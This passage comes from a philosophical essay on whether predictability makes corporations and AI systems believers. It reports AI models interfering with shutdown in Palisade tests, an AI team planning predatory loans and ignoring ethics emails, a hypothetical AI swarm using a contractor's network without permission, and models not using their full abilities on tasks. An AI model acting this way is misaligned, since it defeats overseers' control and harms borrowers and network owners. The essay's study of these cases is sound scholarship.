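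Tollefsen gives little evidence that banks changed because the court ascribed knowledge to one of them. The First Circuit mentioned that the Treasury had recently amended its regulations to make banks combine a customer's same-day transactions. Banks therefore had to track these transactions regardless of what any court said they knew, and they faced heavy fines if they wilfully failed to. Since courts disagree about the collective knowledge doctrine, researchers could compare companies whose local courts accept it with similar companies elsewhere.

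Malle gives a reason to expect ascriptions to influence companies less than they influence people. A disappointed friend can complain in person, but most people never meet a company's representatives, and a company may not notice their blame. Ascriptions can also make it harder to predict what a company will do from what it knows. If a company is guilty whenever one employee knows enough, it has an incentive to make sure that nobody does.

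### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Suppose the process works as Tollefsen describes, and a bank that used to report 40 of every 100 large withdrawals now reports 95. Someone who assumes that the bank knows about these withdrawals and wants to obey the law will predict that it reports every one. That prediction used to be right 40 per cent of the time and is now right 95 per cent of the time. But someone who has read the software manual can now do just as well by predicting that the bank will report whatever the software flags. The bank has become more predictable from both the intentional stance and the design stance, so the intentional stance may have gained no advantage. It would have an advantage if customers found a new way to hide large withdrawals, and the bank noticed and changed its procedures without anyone telling it to.

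On the evidential reading of the argument from prediction, successful prediction is weaker evidence of agency if ascribing attitudes to the company helped cause the success. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money, but the failure doesn't show that whoever started the rumour knew anything about the bank's finances. In the earlier airline example, the probability of success was 0.9 if the airline was an agent and 0.3 if it wasn't. If pressure from courts and the public would make even a company that wasn't an agent behave as people expected, the 0.3 might rise to 0.8. Success would then multiply the odds of agency by only 1.125 instead of 3.

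On the constitutive reading, it doesn't matter how a company became predictable. Parents hold small children to promises the children barely understand, which helps them become people who keep promises. We don't think an adult's intentions are unreal just because other people helped shape them. Likewise, if treating a bank as knowing what its employees know leads it to collect, check and act on information, the law may have helped create an agent.

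If the bank came to know things, in the sense that matters for prediction, only after the court had punished it for ignoring them, then the first ascription was false when the court made it. A bank whose employees had never put the facts together could object on this ground, though the actual Bank of New England hardly could, given what its head tellers knew.

Tollefsen leaves open whether this process gives institutions minds of their own. It may affect only the people inside them, who then produce the behaviour that outsiders expect. One way to test this would be to watch a bank after outside pressure eased. If it kept looking for unreported withdrawals and correcting its own mistakes after the inspectors had lost interest and most of its staff had changed, outsiders' expectations would not fully explain its behaviour. If the reports stopped soon after the inspections did, those expectations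 would probably explain the bank's behaviour better than any aim of its own.

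## Whether the same standard applies to artificial agents

The philosophical premise of the argument from prediction covers anything whose behaviour intentional generalisations reliably predict. It doesn't require the thing to have employees or a legal charter. If being predictable is enough to give an airline beliefs, it should be enough for an equally predictable machine. The parity argument spells this out:

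1. If predictive success is enough to make corporations intentional agents, it is enough to make any system that passes the same test an intentional agent.
2. Predictive success is enough to make corporations intentional agents.
3. Some AI systems pass the same test.
4. Therefore, some AI systems are intentional agents.

People can also run the argument in reverse. Someone who is certain that no AI system believes or wants anything, but accepts that some of them meet the standard, has to conclude that meeting it is not enough to show that something has beliefs or desires. They can then no longer use predictive success to prove that companies have beliefs. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether someone is more confident in the standard or in the claim that AI systems have no beliefs.

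Anyone who reverses the argument needs a reason to deny that AI systems have beliefs. One possible reason is that AI systems only process symbols that got their meaning from people, but the same is true of the airline's spreadsheets. Another is that AI systems feel nothing, but companies don't seem to feel anything either. If these are good reasons, they count against corporate beliefs directly, and the comparison with AI adds nothing. The comparison is most useful to someone who finds it obvious, without further argument, that a chatbot has no beliefs. For that person, the chatbot is a real counterexample of the kind Block imagined with his look-up machine. Even so, it refutes only the claim that agency *consists* in being predictable. A company could still be an agent because of how it forms its attitudes and acts on them.

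One can also accept one kind of agent and reject the other. The standard requires the intentional stance to predict better than the alternatives, and a company has an alternative that a single AI system lacks, since analysts can study what its managers believe and want. Someone who rejects corporate beliefs as redundant, as Moen and Rupert do, can therefore still ascribe beliefs to an AI system. It is harder to defend ascribing beliefs to companies but not to AI systems. If the reason is that companies have people in them, then the ascription is based on those people's minds rather than on predictive success.

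### List's case for artificial agents

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) starts with companies. He argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents. When we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has that property. The justification is provisional because a better theory might explain the behaviour without ascribing the property.

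This requires more than predictive success, since an ascription can be useful without being indispensable. List's evidence is that economists apply rational-actor models to firms and students of international relations apply them to states. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does, but most of the Texas electricity firms fitted it badly. A model's popularity also doesn't show that it is indispensable. Cyert and March, for example, predicted a store's prices from its pricing formula instead.

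List then applies his and Pettit's definition of an agent to machines. The definition requires only representations, motivations and a capacity to act on them. He compares Dennett's test with Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if an observer can't tell its written replies from a person's. List expects systems that do well on one test to do well on the other, but he treats both as evidence rather than definitions. Block's machine supports his caution, since it would do very well in Turing's test without using any representation of how things are.

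Since the definition leaves open what an agent is made of, List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. Kuipers (2012) had already put forward this idea in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He thought there was little risk of robots taking over the world, but held that people already shared it with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. He noted that a company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in its members' minds and skills. He accepted that a tiny company is hardly distinct from the person who runs it, but pointed out that Apple fired its founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. This shows that the two were distinct, but a critic could still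 say that Apple's decision was just the decision of the managers who wanted Jobs to go.

In his later paper on free will, List answers an objection to the idea that AI systems have beliefs, which is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only produce text statistically likely to follow what came before. Such a model may contradict itself when different people ask it the same thing, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. Following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, List replies that a system may predict text better if it contains an accurate map of the world, just as a traveller going from Prague to Toronto does better with true beliefs about the route. Training that rewards only good predictions could therefore produce beliefs as a by-product. List accepts that whether any particular model has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

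His reply doesn't remove a difficulty with judging language models by what they write. The models learned from text by people who had beliefs and desires, so their sentences would sound like those people's whether or not the models had any of their own. On the evidential reading, this weakens the evidence from successful prediction, because it makes such success more likely even if the system is not an agent. What a system does during a long task is probably better evidence than what it writes.

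The other objection is that talk of an AI system's goals is only a useful heuristic, because the system is just carrying out an algorithm. List answers that the same thing can have correct descriptions at several levels. Neuroscientists can describe a voter as a mass of firing neurons, but it is still true that the voter wants lower taxes. Engineers can describe a computer both as electricity flowing through microchips and as a machine running a word processor. This is a good answer to the claim that running an algorithm rules out having beliefs. But a thermostat can also be described at several levels, so we still need a reason to think that a correct description of an AI system at some level includes beliefs.

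List adds that people who build AI systems have a reason to make them intentional agents. If a self-driving car goes through a junction without stopping, its users will want to know why. They could understand an explanation of how the car interpreted the situation, but not an account of millions of calculations. This is a reason to expect more AI systems to be intentional agents in future, but it isn't evidence that present systems have beliefs.

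### Companies act through people

Corporations consist of people and act through them, but AI systems don't. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that the corporate case therefore can't serve as a model for the artificial one. Velasquez had earlier held that companies have only as-if intentions. Here he and Bhargava grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have real beliefs and intentions, and ask whether that would help show that machines can be responsible.

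Bhargava and Velasquez think that settling whether corporations can be responsible would not settle whether AI systems can be. Some people favor punishing companies because it motivates members to prevent wrongdoing, while others object that innocent employees and shareholders suffer too. Neither reason applies to a machine with no people in it. Bhargava and Velasquez also think that a company nearly always has an excuse. It can act only through its members, so it can't refuse to do what they make it do, much like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. An AI system that acts by itself would not have this excuse. They conclude that the case for AI responsibility should be argued directly.

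These arguments concern blame and punishment, so even if they all succeeded, they wouldn't refute the parity argument. Whether we can predict a system from its beliefs and desires doesn't depend on whether punishing it would hurt anyone. The difference that Bhargava and Velasquez describe may even make artificial beliefs easier to defend than corporate ones, as their own example suggests. A racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages, and later gives up his racist views, but the software goes on approving loans in the same racist pattern. They think a racist organisation would change if all its members had a similar change of heart, because the members would start to remove its racist policies.

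Anyone who wanted to predict the next loan decision would therefore have to study the software, because the programmer's present beliefs would be misleading. List makes the point more generally. A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, so he and Pettit needed their impossibility theorem to show that the group's attitudes do not simply reduce to those of its members. He sees no need for a similar theorem about AI, because designers and operators only *cause* an AI system to be as it is, as parents do with their children. The system's attitudes can change while those of its designers and operators stay the same.

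However, if the mortgage software applies one fixed formula to every application, it is like the thermostat under Bennett's test, and may have no beliefs that could differ from the programmer's. The contrast with organisations is also less sharp than it looks, because a bank whose staff had all given up their racist views might go on using an old scoring formula for years if nobody checked it.

### Teams of AI agents

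Bhargava and Velasquez wrote that AI agents do not consist of human agents "or any other agents". This is no longer true of all AI systems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a team of 1,000 AI agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. All ran an early version of the same language model. The researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 results from an earlier proof. They made one agent the lead, with the other 999 as its helpers, and told it to divide up the work. The team took 28.7 hours, and no researcher directed it.

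The team had much of what French looked for in a corporation. It had two offices with different authority, and a shared database in which agents claimed tasks, left notes for each other and recorded finished work. It also had a rule that a proof counted as the team's own work only after an agent had submitted it to the shared collection and an automatic grader had checked it. The organisation mattered, since the first attempts in Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem failed because agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

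An observer could have predicted a good deal about this team by assuming that it wanted to prove the theorem and knew which parts were still missing. Its attitudes may also depend on its members' attitudes, as a company's do, so List's reason for doing without a theorem about AI does not apply to this team. If the 1,000 agents had voted on connected questions, the team could have contradicted itself, as the airline's three directors did. It avoided this because a proof checker, rather than a vote, determined whether the agents had proved each statement.

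Teams also change what follows from Bhargava and Velasquez's argument about excuses. If a company has an excuse because it is at the mercy of its members, so does a team of AI agents, provided the team's members are agents too. But Bhargava and Velasquez's points about harming innocent employees and motivating staff still hold, since the team contains no people.

A team can behave differently from one of its members working alone. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS that compared single agents with "AI organisations" on ten simulated consulting tasks and two software tasks. In every task, the teams did better on the commercial goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted new loans to increase its margins. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because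 it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business performance and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The team planned a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business performance and 0.35 for ethics.

Someone who had watched only the single agent would have expected the team to refuse as well. Treating the team as an agent that wanted higher margins and cared less about borrowers would have given a better prediction. But the researchers explained the result by looking inside the team. Agents with narrow jobs, such as calculating financial projections, never considered the problem as a whole, and some ignored colleagues' emails raising ethical concerns or left those colleagues out of later conversations. Moen could reasonably say that this explanation makes the team's own desires redundant. Parity therefore still holds between companies and AI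 teams, since both face the redundancy objection, while a single AI system does not.

### Comparing companies and AI systems

An AI agent's goals have more varied origins than a company's, which come from its founders, owners and managers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, list the text the model learned from, the rewards developers used to shape its values, further rewards for solving problems with checkable answers, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the circumstances the agent meets as it works. They compare the training to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only not to urinate in the living room, and the owner won't find out until the puppy gets into the bedroom.

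An analyst had to infer the airline's goal from old route closures, but can read an AI agent's current task in its instructions. It is much harder to predict how the agent will interpret that task in an unfamiliar situation. If an agent only followed its instructions step by step, predicting it would be close to taking the design stance. But Arbel and colleagues point out that when one method fails, agents try another, such as looking for a substitute for a missing software library. Ascribing a goal to the agent then groups together responses that no single instruction covers, which is what Bennett asked of an intentional explanation. Some of these goals come from people, but Dennett's example of the robot and its sleeping owner suggests that they could still be the agent's own.

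Companies also differ from AI systems in having members who nobody doubts have beliefs, such as an airline's managers. A single AI system has no members, and nobody ascribes beliefs to its microchips, so Rupert's complaint about ascribing more states of a kind we already recognise does not apply. An AI team is an awkward intermediate case. Its members count as believers only if they pass the test themselves, so we have to apply the test to them as well as to the team.

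Many of these members have very limited roles. In a research system that Anthropic describes, each subagent separately explores one aspect of a question and passes a condensed answer to the lead agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but do badly at treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Such a team may be closer to one mind with specialised parts, as Huebner describes, than to a board of directors. Members with no private aims are also less likely to vote dishonestly, as Moen's voters do, though the ignored emails in the bank task show that members can distort a team's decisions without planning to.

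It is less clear whether corporations or AI agents are easier to inspect. Courts can read a company's memos and question its staff, as they did in the tobacco case, but they can't observe what anyone was thinking. Engineers can examine every number in an AI model, but Arbel and colleagues note that hardly anyone knows what those numbers mean, and that two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. However, engineers can save a copy of an AI agent in the middle of a task, change one piece of information and run it again, so they could carry out List's difference-making test for causes as an experiment. We can only imagine how the airline would have acted on a different forecast, but engineers could run copies of the same AI agent many times with each of two forecasts and count how often each forecast led to a fare cut.

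Companies usually last much longer than teams of AI agents. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes more than 1,000 agents working for eight days on a prototype operating system, which is long for an AI team but very short for a firm. Having beliefs doesn't obviously require a long life. But the analyst used the airline's past to work out what it believed and wanted, and a team that existed for 28.7 hours has almost no past. Researchers can make up for this by running the same kind of team repeatedly to learn what such teams tend to do, much as someone might predict what a new airline will do from the history of other airlines.

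### Which thing is the agent

To test a prediction about an AI agent, we have to know what counts as the same agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI model called Claude improve the home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, while the user's Alexa coordinates with them all. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear which AI did it, or even how many AIs there were.

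Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action of an AI to a human being, from "thick" identity, which divides the AIs themselves into stable units with coherent goals. The predictive standard needs thick identity, which they say is hard to establish because agents can form swarms, work with models from other companies, and appear and vanish within minutes. Engineers can also replace an agent's parts one by one until nothing of the original remains, or copy an agent with or without its instructions and its memory of the conversation.

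At least four things could be the agent. The first is the model, a trained network stored as a very large set of numbers. The second is a running copy of the model, one of many that can run at once, each with its own instructions and record of what has happened. The third is a persona, such as a strict Latin tutor, that a user asks a copy to adopt for one conversation. The fourth is a team of copies, perhaps of different models. List holds that agency belongs to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person, rather than a brain, makes choices. This view rules out the hardware but none of the four candidates.

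The number of agents in a system can depend on what we count as an agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions. We could count this as one agent, 16 or nearly 2,000. It also isn't always clear which model is in charge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes two ways of combining a large model with a smaller, cheaper one. In the first, the large model acts like a manager, planning and handing out the work. In the second, the small model does the work and the large one acts like an outside consultant, giving advice on request about once per task.

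Arbel and colleagues propose to count agents by their goals, and explain why with an example of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both, as though they were one agent.

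Shared goals can't be enough, since two strangers who both want to save the whales are still two agents. Arbel and colleagues also draw on John Locke's idea that beliefs and desires belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to work together. This fits the predictive standard well. Suppose one helper in Martin's team discovers that a statement is harder to prove than it looked. We shouldn't ascribe this knowledge to the model, because another copy, which is helping somebody with a recipe, will never act on it. At first only the helper knows. Once the helper leaves a note in the shared database, the others can plan around the problem, and an observer can predict what the team will do by supposing that the team knows. The bank was better treated as ignorant because its two employees never spoke to each other and left no such note.

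The right unit may therefore depend on the attitude. A reluctance to help with fraud might show up in nearly every copy of a model, and we could then reasonably ascribe it to the model. But a desire for correct Latin verb endings belongs to the tutor and disappears when the conversation ends.

Some evidence suggests that AI models' behaviour is sensitive to these distinctions. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 by Palisade Research, which tested whether models would interfere with being shut down. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial trials. The models that resisted did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the warning may also have led the models to imitate the many stories in which a machine fights to survive, so the result is weak evidence about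 where one agent ends and another begins.

Corporations are much easier to count than AI systems, because each has a charter and an entry in a public register, and the law treats it as the same company even after every employee has left. But the registered company isn't always the agent. Kuipers noted that companies can split, merge, own one another and set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. A group with 50 subsidiaries may follow a single plan, and the tobacco companies pursued a common aim through an enterprise that was not a legal person. Predicting such firms requires looking for beliefs and desires that work together, as it does with AI systems, but the register provides a good starting point that AI systems lack.

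Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and an action would count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, since they could lose the money and computing power they needed if they made a mistake. Badly organised corporations would run out of both. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as coherent agents, whichever AIs worked for them. This forecast relies on the kind of selection that Friedman described. The Texas auctions are a reason for caution, because firms there bid badly for many months without being driven out of the market.

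## Tests of how well beliefs and desires predict AI systems

The parity argument requires that some AI systems pass the test that companies are supposed to pass. Researchers can check this more easily for AI systems than for companies, because they can give one model thousands of choices and change a single detail each time. Computer scientists have also turned Dennett's idea into formulas for measuring how much assuming that a system has a goal improves predictions of its behavior.

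### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing any system that receives inputs and produces outputs. An observer can describe it as a device, by giving a rule for which outputs follow which inputs. Or the observer can describe it as an agent, by naming a goal and supposing that the system mostly does what serves that goal best. Each description gives the system's actual behaviour some probability. If the observer starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' theorem gives

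P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Suppose a cleaning robot comes to a junction three times in each of four rooms. Its charger is to the left in some rooms and to the right in others, and the robot turns towards it all 12 times. An observer thinks the robot wants to reach its charger but doesn't know how often it makes mistakes. If the observer considers every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely beforehand, the probability of 12 correct turns is 1/13.

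An observer who treats the robot as a device doesn't know its rule for any of the rooms. If every chance of turning left seems equally likely beforehand, the probability of the three turns it made in one room is 1/4. For all four rooms it is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore

(1/13) / (1/13 + 1/256) ≈ 0.95.

If the robot had made all 12 turns in the same room, both descriptions would have given those turns a probability of 1/13, and the observer would have learned nothing. Describing the robot as having a goal helps only because one goal covers all four rooms, while describing it as a device takes four separate rules. This is much like Bennett's test for intentional explanations.

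An observer who considers more goals may also find it less likely that the robot is an agent. If the observer had begun with ten equally likely goals, and the other nine fitted the robot's turns badly, the 1/13 would shrink to about 1/130, and the probability of agency would be only about two thirds.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them.

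| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times more probable it made the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 |

The random path shows a weakness of the method. The method gives the triangle a 92 per cent chance of being a device, although both descriptions predict a random path poorly. A system can therefore count as an agent merely because the observer's other description predicts it even worse.

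In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer assumed that the triangle had only one goal, the device description was much more probable. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, with a probability penalty for each change, the agent description was more probable. An analyst who explains every surprise by inventing a new desire applies no such penalty.

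Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting descriptions by length, so that each extra binary digit halves a description's weight. This has the same problem as Dennett's "Real Patterns", which treats short descriptions as if they were easy to use. A device description may contain a complete planning program, which lets it reproduce whatever an agent would do, so the agent description's advantage is limited to about the length of that program, however long the observer watches. They therefore suggest a weighting that also accounts for computing time.

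### Scoring goals against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, the observer works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The observer then picks the level that best predicts what the system does, and compares those predictions with random guesses. MacDermott and colleagues call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness, because entropy is a measure of randomness.

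Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements equally well. Systems score lower for easy goals than for hard ones. In a larger grid, the score of a system that always behaved optimally fell as the target area grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it.

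This measure covers only the reliability half of the predictive standard, because it compares the goal with chance and not with a rival description. A thermostat that always switches correctly would get the highest score for wanting a steady temperature, although a simple mechanical rule predicts it just as well. The comparison between agents and devices is a better test because it includes a rival description.

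The score also depends on which kinds of goals the test considers. If goals can be about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering goals about the effects of those actions. They add that measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces would not be very informative. Tests of language models are therefore more convincing when the models' choices have consequences that someone can measure separately.

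In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. With two mice, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

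An observer can often find out what the mouse wants by changing the situation, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread. The offer of a quiet discount would distinguish the proud airline from the optimistic one in the same way. The problem of the two mice also arises in the Texas electricity auctions, where Hortaçsu and colleagues made it manageable by assuming that firms think only a few steps ahead about their rivals. A score that depends on the observer's choice of model can still be objective once that choice is made. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) argues that there may be no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but that how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer is an objective matter.

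### Whether models use their abilities

When a language model does a task badly, it may have been unable to do better, or it may not have used the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the score

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

This score has the same form as the one Hortaçsu and Puller gave to electricity firms, but the benchmark is the same model at full effort, where theirs was a perfect bidder. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 18 cm. If it actually reaches 17 cm, it scores 2/3, because it has gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice.

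The researchers first tested the parts of the task separately to find out what each model was capable of. In the measuring test, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was inaccurate, so it needed several. They then gave each model the whole task, finding the two tallest of three to five blocks and stacking them. All eight models took fewer measurements per block in larger tasks than when measuring was their only job, and most built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then relied on a single reading of each.

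Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and also on a test of how readily they would rebuild a fallen tower, so the score seems to measure a fairly general disposition. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell short of its full abilities.

An analyst who assumed that these models wanted the tallest tower and would do their best to build it would have overestimated most of them. But the researchers measured only how far models pursued the goal in their instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that wanted both a tall tower and a quick finish might sensibly stop measuring early. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested,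 so the scores are poor evidence about current systems.

### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which outcomes models would choose without being given a goal. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

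They then gave every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average value of 2, *y* has an average value of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random preferences would form cycles in a quarter of sets. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time. As models got larger, they had fewer cyclic preferences and chose the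 highest-value option more often, and the researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in the models.

Some of these values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny any such preference if asked directly. An interpreter then has to decide whether the model's choices or its direct answer is better evidence of what it wants. The interpreter should favor whichever better predicts the model's behavior, but testing that requires seeing the model do something other than answer questions.

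### How coherent the preferences are

Anyone can find some set of values that roughly fits a fixed list of choices, so changing the options is a better test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A series might run from a country that tolerates a little criticism of its government to one that fully protects such criticism. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As the versions become more attractive, a model with coherent preferences should never become less likely to choose them over the same statement.

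On average, the 16 model configurations tested passed for 59.5 per cent of the combinations of series and statement. The highest pass rate was 80.1 per cent, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 when it could reason before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The results did not improve steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini. When the models had to choose between two versions from the same series, they preferred the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so their failures did not come simply from misunderstanding which versions were better.

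These figures are less damaging to the predictive standard than they look, because a series has six steps and a single drop at any of them counts as a failure. If drops occurred independently, a model with an 8 per cent chance of a drop at each step would pass about 60 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether a version's position in its series helped to predict choices they had held back. Given one trial in which a model chose the version and one in which it didn't, their predictions ranked the two correctly about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they shuffled the positions. An analyst could therefore predict these models fairly well by ascribing preferences to them, as long as the analyst didn't expect the preferences to be perfectly consistent.

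The failures were partly systematic, however. Across the models that answered without reasoning, the pass rate was 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species but 38 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they were trained on, which are greater on some subjects than others.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also tests whether noise can explain the inconsistencies. Cycles were more common than they would be if a model had one ranking and made random errors, even when the prompt's wording and the order of the options stayed the same. As the title implies, several rankings predict such a model better than one. For example, a model might sometimes rank rescues by the number of lives saved and at other times by the victims' ages. An analyst who knew in advance which ranking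 the model would use could still predict it well, but one who picked the ranking after seeing the model's choice could explain almost any choice.

Models are also inconsistent when judging other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. Someone who would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a mug should be indifferent between the lamp and the mug plus $20. The models' answers were not consistent in this way. Some of the incoherence in a model's apparent desires may therefore come from difficulty making consistent numerical judgements rather than from the desires themselves.

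### Whether the preferences move anything

A person who wants to save a thousand lives will usually work harder if they believe that good work will save those lives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They worked out the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in much the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The resulting rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back.

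They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without being told which version each came from.

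The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Difference between the prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high / outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort / no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer / "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome / no outcome | 40.5% |

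The models' preferences made no detectable difference to their work across 8,400 pairs of prompts. The models did not write better when offered the prospect of saving a thousand lives than when offered nothing. Letting them reason before writing their essays did not change this.

Correctly predicting a different kind of behaviour from the same supposed desires would be stronger evidence than the high accuracy on held-back choices. The studies of Texas electricity firms did not test this. Zhou and Ackerman did, with language models, and the prediction failed.

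The models may have wanted to save lives but not believed that the sponsor would pay, which would have given them no reason to try harder. But they wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful. If they disbelieved every promise about what the sponsor would fund, they should have ignored the harmful ones too. Harmful words may still have triggered a response that developers had trained into the models, whatever they believed about the sponsor.

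The preferences can predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are more like questionnaire answers than effort is, since they also express a judgement about an outcome. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models available because of the cost.

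### What an interpretivist should say

These results should affect which beliefs and desires an interpretivist ascribes to language models. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have asked what an interpretivist should say ChatGPT wants. Developers first train language models to predict the next word, but a desire to do that would not alone lead anyone to expect a chatbot to refuse a request when it could easily guess how the text would continue.

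The experiments on incentives support ascribing to the model a desire to do what users ask, within limits that developers have set. Someone who ascribed this desire would expect a plea for effort to improve the writing, and would not expect the sponsor's plans to matter unless they were harmful. The desire less easily explains why the model writes better when told it is "world-class" rather than "skilled". That result fits better with the idea that the model is playing a character and writes as the person in the prompt would.

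Role-play need not rule out desires, since an interpreter may be able to predict the character well for as long as it lasts. But the interpreter should then ascribe the desires to the character, and has to work them out again when the prompt changes. A single sentence can change the character's aims, so they are less stable than a company's, which usually survive a change of staff.

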